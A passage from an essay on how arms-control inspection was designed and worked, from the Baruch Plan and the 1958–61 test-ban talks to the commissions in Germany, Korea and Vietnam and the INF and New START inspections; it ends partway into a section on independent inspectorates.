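But confidentiality makes an administrator's findings less credible. If the administrator announces that B has complied but won't show the evidence, A has to take the announcement on trust, and may suspect that the administrator cares more about peace than accuracy. Publishing the evidence would remove that suspicion, but it would also expose B's secrets. A delegate from A could examine the evidence and vouch for it at home, but that delegate is the person B least wants inside its bases.

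## What negotiators argued when they had to choose, 1946 to 1961

American and Soviet negotiators faced many of these problems between 1946 and 1961, first in talks on controlling atomic energy and then in talks on banning nuclear tests. Each government explained at length what it feared from the design the other preferred.

### Baruch's authority and the Soviet veto

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control every atomic activity dangerous to world security. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the idea to a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had largely shaped. Baruch wanted penalties for any state that held an illegal bomb, seized the authority's plants or wilfully interfered with its work.

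Under the UN Charter, however, each of the five great powers could veto a penalty. Baruch did not want the veto to protect violators. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable home from Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, quotes the passage in which Baruch admitted that his plan "goes straight to the veto power". Time's *International Faces to the Sun* described warm applause for Baruch's speech, followed by private complaints from delegates that the clause on the veto was "unrealistic".

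The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days. As Smith (1946) reported in a telegram, he proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones, which only the United States had. The Soviet Union later also proposed a control commission, but under the Security Council, where Soviet delegates could veto any punishment.

On 30 December the UN commission voted 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report containing Baruch's ban on the veto. Gromyko again objected to losing the veto, according to the New York Herald Tribune's account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote gave him some grounds, because the Soviet Union and its one ally could expect to lose any contested decision in such a body. But the talks may have failed for another reason. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for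 International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

By May 1955 Moscow had accepted a single control organ for disarmament and proposed an international commission to supervise a test ban. Clemens and Griffiths (1965) note in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* that Moscow still left action against violators to the Security Council. Premier Nikolai Bulganin said it was "possible to have controllers, but not to exert control". The Soviet government argued that inspectors could never be sure of finding hidden bombs, so inspection would create "a false sense of security".

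### Two blueprints for a test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and held 353 meetings before giving up in January 1962. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) reconstructed the talks from verbatim records and interviews with American, British and UN officials. They mention no Soviet interviewees, so they had to infer Moscow's motives from what its leaders and delegates said.

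Scientists from both sides had already recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts, equipped with seismographs and other instruments. The instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and in those cases only a visit to the site could show which it was. The negotiators therefore had to decide who would run the posts and who could order a visit.

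The Western powers proposed a single administrator under a commission of states that would decide most things by majority. Inspectors would go out whenever a tremor met criteria fixed in advance. Each post would have a staff of 61, and no citizen of the host country could hold a technical job there. The network would have needed about 10,000 people, more than twice the staff of the UN Secretariat.

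The first Soviet plan had no administrator. Its commission could take no important decision unless all three nuclear powers agreed, and if a state refused an inspection, the commission could only report the disagreement to the other parties and the Security Council. Citizens of the host country would run each post, watched by one or two foreign "controllers" who could check the instruments, countersign reports and record their dissent. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, liked to say that each side would control the other. The plan came close to having the parties inspect each other, overseen by a commission of delegates.

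Jacobson and Stein write that the West took its position because it feared knowing about a violation without being able to prove it. The only real penalty for Soviet cheating would have been for the West to resume testing, and Western leaders thought that voters and uncommitted countries would accept this only if the evidence was public and incontestable. They wanted an independent inspectorate partly because its findings would carry more weight than those of American intelligence. Jacobson and Stein note that this assumption was unproven and underrated governments' ability to shape opinion at home.

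The Soviet government said it feared espionage and an organisation run by its opponents. It had been in a permanent minority in the early UN, where the United States and Britain could usually command a majority. The fear of espionage had some basis, since the CIA counted "opening up" the Soviet Union among the gains from a test ban.

### What each side gave up

Both sides moved a long way from these plans. On staffing, the West argued that Soviet technicians at a Soviet post would have conflicting loyalties to their country and the organisation. The Soviet Union replied that international secretariats were mostly Western, so an "international" staff would be a Western one. By the end of 1959 they agreed in principle to divide each post's staff into thirds, so that of 30 specialists, 10 would be Soviet, 10 British or American, and 10 from other countries.

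They then disagreed about the last ten. If the administrator recruited all of them from Western allies, the West would supply 20 of the 30. Moscow wanted to split the ten equally between Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted countries. The Western powers answered that some countries fitted none of these groups, that alignments change, and that the administrator's judgement deserved some trust. They never resolved this, although it concerned only a few people at each post.

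The negotiators argued longer over the veto. In January 1959 Tsarapkin listed seven kinds of decision that would require the agreement of all three nuclear powers, including those on accusations, inspections, senior appointments and the budget. The Americans had just presented new seismic data suggesting that far more tremors would need on-site inspection than the scientists had thought, which gave Moscow another reason to want a veto.

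By November the negotiators had found ways around most of the items on the list. For example, Moscow dropped its veto over accusations once the West agreed that the organisation would not accuse anyone. Moscow also offered to give up its veto over inspections in exchange for an annual quota. A quota limits how much a host has to reveal without letting it choose which suspicious events go unexamined, so it met part of the Soviet objection and weakened detection less than a veto would. But the two sides remained far apart on the number. In 1961 the West wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow offered three. Moscow then ignored an American proposal for a scale that started at 12 inspections for up to 60 large tremors a year and added one for every five tremors after that, up to a maximum of 20.

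The division of seats on the commission mattered because some decisions were not subject to a veto. The table shows what the results would have been under three formulas for dividing the seats if each bloc had voted together.

| Seats (Western, Soviet, uncommitted) | Simple majority | Uncommitted votes the West needs | Uncommitted votes the Soviet side needs | Can the Soviet side alone stop a two-thirds vote? |
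|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2-2, the West's formula until 1961 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | No |
| 3-3-1, Moscow's formula until 1961 | 4 of 7 | The only one | The only one | Yes |
| 4-4-3, the West's offer of 1961 | 6 of 11 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Yes |

The last column shows why the Soviet Union offered in December 1959 to let a two-thirds majority approve the budget if the West accepted 3-3-1. With those seats, the Soviet side could still have blocked the budget by itself. The West objected to 3-3-1 partly because it put too great a burden on the one uncommitted member.

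### The administrator Moscow accepted

Moscow agreed to have an administrator in December 1958, after the British delegate assured Tsarapkin that this official could not order an inspection of a suspicious underground event without a directive from the commission. The two sides later agreed that all three nuclear powers must approve the appointment and that the administrator should not represent any side, which they took to mean that the administrator should come from an uncommitted country.

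They disagreed about how closely the commission should control this official. Moscow wanted the treaty to make the administrator "directly subordinated to it in all his acts", while the West would accept only "under its supervision". Moscow also wanted the administrator to have deputies from each bloc. The West at first objected that this would bring national interests into an international staff, but in July 1960 all three governments accepted five deputies, two from each side and one from an uncommitted state.

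The United States proposed keeping the administrator in office until the powers agreed on a successor, but the Soviets objected. When the Security Council could not agree on a successor to Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, the UN had extended his term over strenuous Soviet opposition. The Soviets saw the American clause as a way to make the same manoeuvre legal. The Americans suggested instead that the terms of the administrator and the principal deputy end in different years, and the Soviets agreed.

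Jacobson and Stein conclude that by mid-1960 the control organisation was no longer the main obstacle to a treaty. By then the proposal for a single administrator combined the two models, with an impartial official in charge and representatives of both blocs as deputies.

### The three-man council

The talks resumed on 21 March 1961, after John F. Kennedy had become the American president. Before the Western delegates could present their proposals, Tsarapkin withdrew Soviet support for a single administrator. He proposed a council of three members, one each from the Soviet side, the West and the uncommitted countries, who would "agree amongst themselves on all steps". When the Western delegates asked whether the three would vote, he said only that they would act in agreement. People called the plan the "troika", after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses. The council had nearly the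 same make-up as the divided commission in the earlier voting example, where the unanimity rule blocked every report.

The Western powers went ahead with their own offer, proposing the 4-4-3 commission. They agreed to let each of the three nuclear powers veto the total budget and gave each side a say over its own deputy administrators. Tsarapkin accepted the 4-4-3 commission on 7 April but did not drop his demand for the council.

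The chief American delegate, Arthur Dean, in *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, called the council "an absolute veto on working of control system". He planned to reply that parity on the commission already gave the Russians all the protection they needed. Parity largely met their fear of being outvoted, since the Western bloc could no longer reach a majority with the help of just one uncommitted state. It gave them less protection against an administrator who acted against Soviet interests between meetings. Moscow would have needed two of the three uncommitted members to stop the administrator by majority vote, and its veto over the budget was too broad a measure for a dispute about one inspection.

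The Soviet complaint about the United Nations was of this second kind. After a UN force went to the Congo in 1960, Moscow believed that Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld was using his position there against Soviet interests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that three people replace him, and told Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961 that the Congo had proved the test-ban organisation needed a troika too. In principal-agent terms, Khrushchev feared an agent whom a divided board could not correct.

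The Americans, too, considered the United Nations as well as the test ban when they judged the administrator. A memorandum by Kennedy's disarmament adviser John McCloy, reproduced in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, linked the council to the campaign against a single Secretary-General. McCloy argued that accepting the council would nullify independent inspection, spoil the controls for any later disarmament treaty and help an attack on the UN itself.

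On 30 August 1961 the West finally offered a direct remedy, letting any seven of the eleven commission members dismiss the administrator. The Soviet bloc could have reached seven votes with the support of all three uncommitted states. The delegates never discussed the offer, because Moscow announced that evening that it would resume nuclear testing.

### Could anyone be neutral?

Moscow defended the council by arguing that "there do not and cannot exist neutral men", a claim Robert Menzies attributed to a Soviet memorandum of 4 June 1961 in his *Statement by the Prime Minister* to Australians. He contrasted it with Tsarapkin's confidence in January 1960 that the parties could always find somebody among the "three thousand million human beings on earth". The memorandum also gave the narrower reason that the council was meant to "exclude the possibility that any one side could gain an advantage",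 according to Papers Past's *Meeting On Germany Sought By Russia*.

Taken literally, the claim that nobody can be neutral doesn't fit the Soviet plan, because it would make the council member from the uncommitted countries just a third interested party with a veto. Moscow could also already have refused any candidate for administrator it distrusted.

But the Soviet argument applies even to honest administrators. Suppose the instruments record a tremor that might be a small explosion. Sending inspectors exposes part of the Soviet Union to foreigners, and not sending them leaves the West unsure whether it has missed a test. An honest official has to put one side's worry ahead of the other's, and over many such decisions might consistently favour the same side. A quota or criteria fixed in advance would have reduced this problem, but somebody would still have had to apply them.

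The Western powers trusted an impartial administrator to run the organisation, but they wanted their own people at the site of a suspected explosion. In May 1960 they proposed that Westerners should staff the inspection teams in the Soviet Union and that Soviet citizens should staff those in the West. On 30 August 1961 they offered to take half of each team from uncommitted states, but the other half and the leader would come from the opposing side.

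### What Moscow wanted

Dean's cable also gave five possible reasons for the Soviet reversal, all of which he called "purely speculative". The Soviets might have set an impossible condition so that the Americans would end the talks and take the blame. They might have wanted delay, or concessions on matters such as inspections and staffing. They might have planned to use an American refusal as an excuse to leave and merge the test ban into talks on general disarmament, though Dean thought this unlikely. They might have feared that a single administrator would set a precedent for the disarmament talks, in which case they could still accept one for the test ban alone. Or they might have had no firm plan and felt awkward about accepting a single administrator while attacking the Secretary-General.

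Within a month, the possibility that Dean had thought remote looked more likely. McCloy now expected the Soviets to prolong the talks until they could merge them with wider disarmament negotiations. Tsarapkin said in early May that a treaty was possible only on Soviet terms, according to *Test Ban Talks* (Papers Past). The memorandum that Khrushchev gave Kennedy in Vienna implied that Moscow would drop the three-man council if the powers agreed on a test ban and complete disarmament together. In March 1962 Gromyko went further and offered to accept any Western controls over disarmament if the West accepted the Soviet disarmament plan (the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*).

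These offers suggest that Moscow could accept a single administrator in some circumstances. But they are weak evidence, because Moscow would have had to keep its promise only if the West agreed to disarm, which was very unlikely. American intelligence analysts were also unsure how far Soviet leaders actually wanted disarmament agreements, according to an April 1961 estimate quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

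Moscow may have sincerely disliked the single administrator and also found the issue a convenient way to stall. The Soviet tests that began on 1 September 1961 make its objection look like a pretext. Experts thought the series had taken at least six months to prepare, so work on it had probably begun by the time Tsarapkin proposed the council. Jacobson and Stein add that Moscow could still have taken the final decision much later. They also regard the council as only a slight change from the earlier Soviet demand for deputies from each bloc, and they find distrust of a powerful executive throughout the talks.

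Nobody built the organisation, so the talks offer no evidence of how well either design would have detected tests. Some analysts thought that even the Western draft of April 1961 made so many concessions that a violator could have obstructed the organisation. An administrator might have worked well with four partisan deputies or spent most days settling their arguments.

The three governments eventually avoided the choice. On 3 September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere without international inspection, and Khrushchev rejected it. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It created no commission or administrator, and left each party to watch the others with its national technical means. Underground tests, which had caused most of the argument about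 inspectors, remained legal as long as their radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

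## Case histories of commissions made up of delegates

Governments had set up three commissions of delegates by the time the Geneva talks ended in January 1962, and they created a fourth in 1973. The victors of the First World War ran the first one, in Germany. The other three supervised ceasefires in Korea and Vietnam, and negotiators balanced their membership so that some inspectors were friendly to each side.

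| Commission | Members and votes | Access on paper | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, Germany, 1920–1927 | France 4 votes, Britain 2, Belgium, Italy and Japan 1 each; majority until 1923, then unanimity | Any place in Germany, as often as the commission wished | Germany |
| Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, Korea, inspecting 1953–1956 | Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia; a 2–2 tie blocked any decision | Five ports of entry on each side, and other places where a side reported a violation | The two sides equally |
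| International Control Commission, Vietnam, 1954–1973 | India (chair), Canada and Poland; majority on most matters, unanimity on the gravest | Ports, airfields, frontiers and the demilitarised zone | Mainly the two sides |
| International Commission of Control and Supervision, Vietnam, 1973–1975 | Canada (later Iran), Hungary, Indonesia and Poland; unanimity | Named sites across South Vietnam | The four parties 23 percent each, the four members 2 percent each |

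### Germany, where all the inspectors came from the winning side

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. Separate Allied commissions supervised the army, the navy and aviation. The army commission was the largest, with 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, take these figures from its French president, General Nollet, and consider the staff too small for the job. The commission cost Germany 21.8 million gold marks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, an annotated text of the treaty. Neither Germany nor any friendly state had a seat. The coalition that now monitors sanctions on North Korea similarly includes none of North Korea's allies.

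Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspections by the commission in 39 and a half months, or about 28 a day. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed more than 5.8 million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and 13,000 aeroplanes. The inspectors found many weapons that Germany had hidden, including 600 gun barrels in one plant in Saxony. They also paid informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of anything the informers helped uncover.

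German officials resisted without openly refusing access. The inspectors had to work through German liaison officers, and when one failed to appear, the head of a factory or barracks had an excuse to turn the inspectors away. In January 1921 the naval commission complained that the destruction of war material was "once more almost at a standstill". Crowds in Ingolstadt and Passau stoned Allied vehicles in 1922, though the British general who reported the attacks called them exceptional.

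The treaty also didn't define war material. General Morgan, a British member of the commission, asked whether it included field kitchens, lorries, or steel ingots that had been forged but not yet bored into guns. Another British general found that sporting and military rifles were made on practically the same machines. The commission had to rule case by case, and Germany disputed many of the rulings.

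France had the most votes, though Tanner gives it four of nine in one place and three of eight in another. With four of nine, it needed only one ally to get its way. The commission gained a good deal of autonomy from the Allied governments, and its French leanings antagonised the British. Each delegate may have served his own government faithfully, but the commission as a whole moved towards French policy. The theory of obedient delegates doesn't predict this form of bureaucratic drift. In 1923 the Allied ambassadors in Paris, who oversaw the commission, corrected the drift by requiring unanimity, which gave Britain a veto.

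Tanner writes that the commission's work slowed considerably afterwards. The new voting rule may not have been the main reason, because in January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in a dispute over reparations. German authorities' passive resistance then stopped most inspections for nearly two years. When the inspectors returned, they made more than 2,000 visits in five months. They found that Germany had met the terms in 95 percent of cases, but the Allies thought the other 5 percent serious enough to delay withdrawing troops from the Rhineland. The commission's report accused Germany of giving young men military training and hiding surplus weapons, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925). A commission that requires unanimity can therefore still accuse the state it inspects if no member wants to protect that state.

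The commission was much worse at finding what Germany did abroad. German officers and companies tested tanks, aircraft and poison gas in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no right to go. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on this secret cooperation, but days later the Allies still agreed to withdraw the commission. They had signed the Locarno treaties with Germany a year earlier, settling its western borders, and General Morgan described the withdrawal as a concession made in return for those treaties.

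Marshal Foch, who headed the Allied military committee above the commission, announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* reported that this was untrue and that Foch knew it. According to the British government (Hansard, 1933), the commission's final report went to the League of Nations in July 1927 and stayed in the archives. A Belgian senator made parts of it public in November 1933, ten months after Hitler had taken power. According to Papers Past's *Germany's Obligations*, the report described hidden arms, new fortifications, a militarised police force and military training whose ultimate aim was war.

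The inspectors reported fairly well on what happened inside Germany, but their governments suppressed the findings. An independent inspectorate might have published its report sooner, but it would have had no more right to visit a Soviet airfield. After 1927 the League's council could order further investigations in Germany by majority vote, but Burns and Urquidi found that nobody ever asked for one.

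The commission did little to build trust. Germans associated uniformed foreign officers with defeat and factory closures, and France kept large forces ready even while its inspectors were at work. Tanner argues that German resentment eventually outweighed any gain in security. But the treaty's terms caused much of that resentment, and Germans would probably have disliked any inspectors who enforced them.

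### Korea, where the hosts on both sides closed the gates

In Korea, two members of the commission could stop a report, as the visit to Uiju showed. But the commission also had such poor access that a better voting rule might not have saved it.

The armistice provided for twenty inspection teams, ten at fixed ports of entry and ten mobile. Poland and Czechoslovakia each sent about 300 people, with their own radio trucks, interpreters, cooks and bands. Switzerland began with 96 people and, like Sweden, relied on the hosts for vehicles and communications. Although the members were formally equal, they therefore differed in how much they could do without the hosts' help.

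Geography also made the inspections uneven. The UN Command brought most of its supplies into South Korea by sea and air, through places where the Polish and Czechoslovak officers could watch. North Korea shared a long land border with China and could move supplies across it without using the ports of entry. The UN Command became convinced that the North was rearming undetected while the commission held back only the South. The Swedes and Swiss also doubted that the inspections were even-handed.

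Complaints about violations had no effect. As Jonsson explains, the Military Armistice Commission passed the neutral commission's reports to the commanders of the two sides, and no outside body with the authority to act received them.

South Korea's government had never wanted the commission. In July 1954 its military warned the inspectors to leave, and demonstrators tried to enter their camp at Incheon. The commission then cut its teams by about half. In August 1955 President Syngman Rhee demanded that the inspectors leave, and 1,200 railway workers and 300 veterans tried to storm a compound on Wolmi Island. American soldiers held them back with tear gas.

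On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was provisionally suspending the armistice's rules on the commission's work. It called this a "remedial step" in a report that the State Department summarises. The teams left the southern ports on 9 June, and those in the North withdrew within days. From then on the commission mostly recorded figures that the two sides chose to give it. In January 1958 the United States deployed nuclear-capable missiles and artillery in South Korea.

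A single administrator could have reported the North's obstruction, but South Korea would probably have objected to an official who reported American shipments. An inspector confined to a few ports would still have missed what crossed the Chinese border. The two host governments did more than the commission's membership to keep it from detecting violations, though the membership better explains why it didn't say plainly that inspections weren't working. The case shows little sign of bureaucratic drift.

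### Vietnam, where India had the deciding vote

The Geneva agreement of 1954 divided Vietnam between a communist North and a Western-backed South. The International Control Commission, which monitored the agreement, avoided the Korean commission's tied votes because it had three members. Canada was close to the West and Poland to the Soviet bloc, so each had to win over India.

Słowiak's *The Role of the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam* (2019) quotes an August 1954 instruction from the Polish archives, which told Poland's delegate that "tactics requires that the Indians should not be antagonized". Canada's cabinet accepted its seat on the commission partly because it thought no other Western country was better placed to work with India.

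The Polish delegates had more freedom than the Canadians expected. They received instructions in Warsaw and consulted officials in Moscow and Beijing on the way, but once they arrived they decided for themselves how to shield North Vietnam. Canada knew so little about the region that it asked the US State Department for background material. A delegate can therefore depend on an ally for information without taking orders from it.

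One of the commission's early tasks was to ensure that civilians could move to whichever half of the country they preferred. It counted 892,876 people going south and 4,269 going north. Northern officials withheld travel permits, blocked the way to the offices that issued them and kept ordinary people away from the inspectors. Selected party members staged protests and handed over petitions in their place. The commission had no power to enforce compliance, and its strongest measure was a letter to Britain and the Soviet Union, which had chaired the Geneva conference. Słowiak nonetheless finds that the mere presence of its officials sometimes prevented violations in the early years, when both Vietnamese governments still feared bad publicity.

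This influence faded as each government came to rely on a more powerful patron. The commission also faced the same imbalance as the one in Korea. The Canadian diplomat John Holmes observed that it could prove violations in the South, where American equipment arrived in plain view, but not in the North. If both sides broke the agreement equally often, and the commission caught 80 percent of violations in the South and 20 percent in the North, it would report four southern violations for every northern one. A reader unaware of the difference in access would conclude that the South broke the agreement four times as often.

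The commission's most useful report came on 2 June 1962. India and Canada found that North Vietnam had sent armed men and supplies to attack the southern government. The commission also found that South Vietnam had accepted more American military aid than the agreement allowed and had entered what amounted to a military alliance with the United States. Poland dissented from the findings against the North, and India wrote a rebuttal. The State Department published the report, the dissent and the rebuttal together that July.

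Later evidence supports the commission's two main findings, that each side had violated the agreement. North Vietnam had organised a supply route to the South in 1959, and the number of American military advisers had risen from under a thousand at the end of 1960 to several thousand by the time of the report. Because the commission could publish both a majority finding and a dissent, readers could see that the non-aligned member had sided with the accusers. But the report came about three years after the supply route opened, a long wait for a government under attack.

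Both hosts had hindered the commission's attempts to check for war material, and in April 1962 it had protested to each of them. According to the report, as quoted in a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1962), South Vietnam had persistently denied the commission the right to inspect since December 1961. Britain proposed that the two co-chairmen ask both governments to cooperate again. The Soviet Union didn't take up the idea, and in its reply of 2 July it blamed American violations for the situation (Hansard, 1962). The commission had found a way around a single member's veto, but its report went to two governments that had to agree before they could act on it.

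In May 1963 the Polish delegate reported to Warsaw on private talks with Pham Van Dong, the premier of North Vietnam, one of the states under inspection. The Wilson Center's *Ciphergram No. 7237* (1963) records that the participants agreed on the need to keep to the principle of "not activating" the commission, which meant keeping the inspectors idle. For tactical reasons, they would still raise points of their own from time to time. For the other parties, this was a serious failure of reporting quality.

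North Vietnam also came to distrust the commission, and India in particular. Ha Van Lau, the North Vietnamese officer who dealt with the commission, complained to a Polish official in November 1963 that it took American orders through its Indian delegate. According to the official's cable (Chodorek 1963), the North planned to mention only the commission's organisational and financial difficulties to the co-chairmen. Ha Van Lau's complaint is better evidence of distrust than a public attack would be, because he was speaking privately to an ally. It also suggests that a neutral member may lose one side's trust by doing its job.

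On 13 February 1965, days after the United States began a series of air raids on North Vietnam, the commission issued another special report. This time India sided with Poland in treating the raids as a violation. Canada dissented, arguing that the raids could not be understood apart from the North's aggression against the South. Washington and Saigon had announced the raids, so no inspector was needed to establish that they had happened. The members mainly disagreed about which events belonged in the report.

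Delegates could argue about physical evidence too. The Geneva conference had also set up a commission in Cambodia with the same three members. When it investigated a helicopter attack on the village of Prey Toul, it saw fragments of American-made rockets and a grenade of a kind that American helicopters fired. Time reported that the Canadian delegate asked to have it recorded that he considered the grenade "unusually rusty". He may have been right, but this was also the kind of doubt that would help the United States, Canada's ally.

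The commission in Vietnam lasted until 1973 but was short of money and vehicles. It often had to travel in government convoys, which made surprise inspections impossible. In 1972 India upgraded its diplomatic relations with North Vietnam but not with the South, and South Vietnam forced the Indian delegation out.

### Why Canada left the second commission

The Paris agreement of January 1973 replaced the International Control Commission in Vietnam with the International Commission of Control and Supervision. The new commission had Canada and Indonesia on one side and Hungary and Poland on the other, and each country sent 290 people. The negotiators weakened the new body by returning to an even number of members and requiring unanimity for every report. Members who disagreed could send their views to the parties, but these did not count as reports of the commission.

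Canada had spent almost two decades on the old commission and expected trouble, so it adopted what it called an "open-mouth policy", telling the press what its inspectors had seen whenever the commission couldn't agree. The policy gave the public some of the information that the unanimity rule kept out of official reports. It also made Canada look like a party to the dispute, since the other members could answer that its statements were only Canadian opinions.

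The fighting never really stopped. The two sides alleged some 18,000 ceasefire violations, with more than 76,000 people killed, wounded or missing. On 7 April 1973 North Vietnamese gunners fired on two of the commission's helicopters. One landed safely, but a missile destroyed the other and killed everyone on board, including a Canadian, an Indonesian and two Hungarian officers. On 29 May Canada announced that it would leave, saying it had come to supervise a ceasefire and was instead watching a war. Its delegation left at the end of July and Iran took its place. The commission's work ended with South Vietnam's defeat in 1975.

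A single administrator could have published Canada's findings in the name of the whole agreement, but would have faced the same risk of missile attack. Plainer reports probably would not have changed much on the ground, since both Vietnamese governments already knew the war was continuing.

### Rivals who inspected each other

In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement limiting launchers for long-range missiles. No third party monitored either agreement. Each government watched the other with its national technical means, and the two created a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss apparent violations. The commission had no inspectors and no power to rule against either side. Each side appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who met at least twice a year and kept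 the proceedings private unless both sides agreed to publish them.

The commission nevertheless settled several disputes, including two in which a government changed its behaviour without having to admit guilt. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw a Soviet air-defence radar operating during missile tests, which might have meant that the Soviet Union was adapting it for missile defence. The Americans raised the matter, the Soviet side denied any violation, and the activity soon stopped. Moscow complained that shelters the Americans had built over missile silos blocked the view from satellites, and the United States eventually cut the shelters' size by about half.

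The commission failed on a more important case. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border where the treaty required early-warning radars to be. Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989, after six years of private meetings and public accusations, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty.

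The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added inspectors. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over thirteen years.

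The treaty also allowed each country to keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile factories, the Americans at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviets at a plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted. Its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so a shipment of SS-25s could have hidden SS-20s. The Americans measured vehicles leaving the gate that were large enough to hold a banned missile, could look inside a limited number of missile canisters each year, and later installed an X-ray machine. In March 1990, after an argument over how the machine should work, Soviet officials sent missiles out without letting the Americans X-ray them. The inspectors reported this to Washington, and the two governments then settled the procedure.

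Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty couldn't see everything. In 1990, East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned the Soviet Union from keeping. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty was signed, so whether this was a violation remained in dispute. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001, so neither side had the right under the treaty to send inspectors when the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned cruise missile. The treaty's joint commission discussed the charge in 2016 and 2017, but Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

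New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, with each bomber counted as one warhead. Each side declared where its missiles and bombers were and could inspect the other 18 times a year. In ten of these inspections, inspectors could visit a base with deployed weapons, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Under a form of managed access, the host first covered the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. A Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with disagreements and could act only if both sides consented.

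Such inspections are valuable because the inspectors choose what to inspect. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on 5 percent of its missiles, and inspectors picked ten missiles a year at random. They would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one violation in a year (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 79 percent chance within three years. If the country cheated on a larger scale, the chance of detection would be even higher. The calculation assumes that the host can't remove the extra warheads between the inspectors' announcement of a target and their arrival, which is why the treaty restricted movement at the site during that time.

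The two countries made 328 inspections. Full use of both quotas for nine years would have meant 324, so each side used almost all the inspections it was allowed. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working on equal terms. It called off a meeting of the joint commission that November. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying, and the next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. American officials later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, a question that inspections could have helped to answer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

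### How opposed parties produced findings that balanced panels could not

The most direct explanation is that the rivals didn't have to agree before the evidence left the site. At Votkinsk an American team recorded what it had seen, a Soviet escort could add comments, and the report went to Washington either way. The joint commission met afterwards, when both governments already had their evidence. Having the parties inspect each other therefore avoids the kind of veto that stopped the report on Uiju. The 1962 report on Vietnam supports this explanation, since it was useful because Poland could dissent but couldn't block it.

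Reciprocity helped as well. An American official who delayed a Soviet team in Utah could expect trouble for Americans at Votkinsk. The outsiders in Korea and Vietnam had nothing comparable to offer or withhold, because no Swedish or Canadian base was open to inspection in return. But reciprocity works only while both sides value their own access. Once Russia decided it could do without inspections in the United States, the threat of losing them had little effect.

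The Americans and Soviets could also check inspectors' findings against satellite images and detailed declarations. They were counting large objects they had defined in advance, often with photographs and dimensions. In contrast, the inspectors in Germany had to decide whether a field kitchen was a weapon, and those in Vietnam had to look for rifles and men on jungle paths. Even better inspectors would have found those tasks hard, whatever the voting rule.

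The two governments also wanted these particular agreements to last, at least for a time, and they weren't fighting each other. These conditions may matter more than the design of the inspections. The same rivals failed to agree on inspectors between 1958 and 1962, when political conditions were worse. Korea's Military Armistice Commission also brought two sides together without a third party, but such meetings don't produce agreement if the rivals still expect to fight.

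Political conditions largely determined whether inspectors could reach the evidence, and the reporting rules determined what happened to it afterwards. Changing those rules in Korea, or in Vietnam in 1973, would probably have produced plainer reports of obstruction but not many more discoveries of hidden weapons.

The INF Treaty did best on trust, since Washington and Moscow admitted each other's inspectors for thirteen years and destroyed a whole class of missiles. Bureaucratic drift was hardly an issue because each government could recall its own team at any time. The main drawback was that other governments received neither the inspectors' notes nor a record of the private meetings. When Washington and Moscow disagreed about the Russian cruise missile, America's European allies had to rely on their own intelligence or on what the United States chose to share.

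## Case histories of independent inspectorates

An independent inspectorate reports to all its member states at once. America's European allies had no such body to rely on in the dispute over the Russian missile. Two such inspectorates have long records. The IAEA has inspected under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since the early 1970s, and the OPCW has inspected chemical plants and weapons stores since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997.

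### From the swab to the vote

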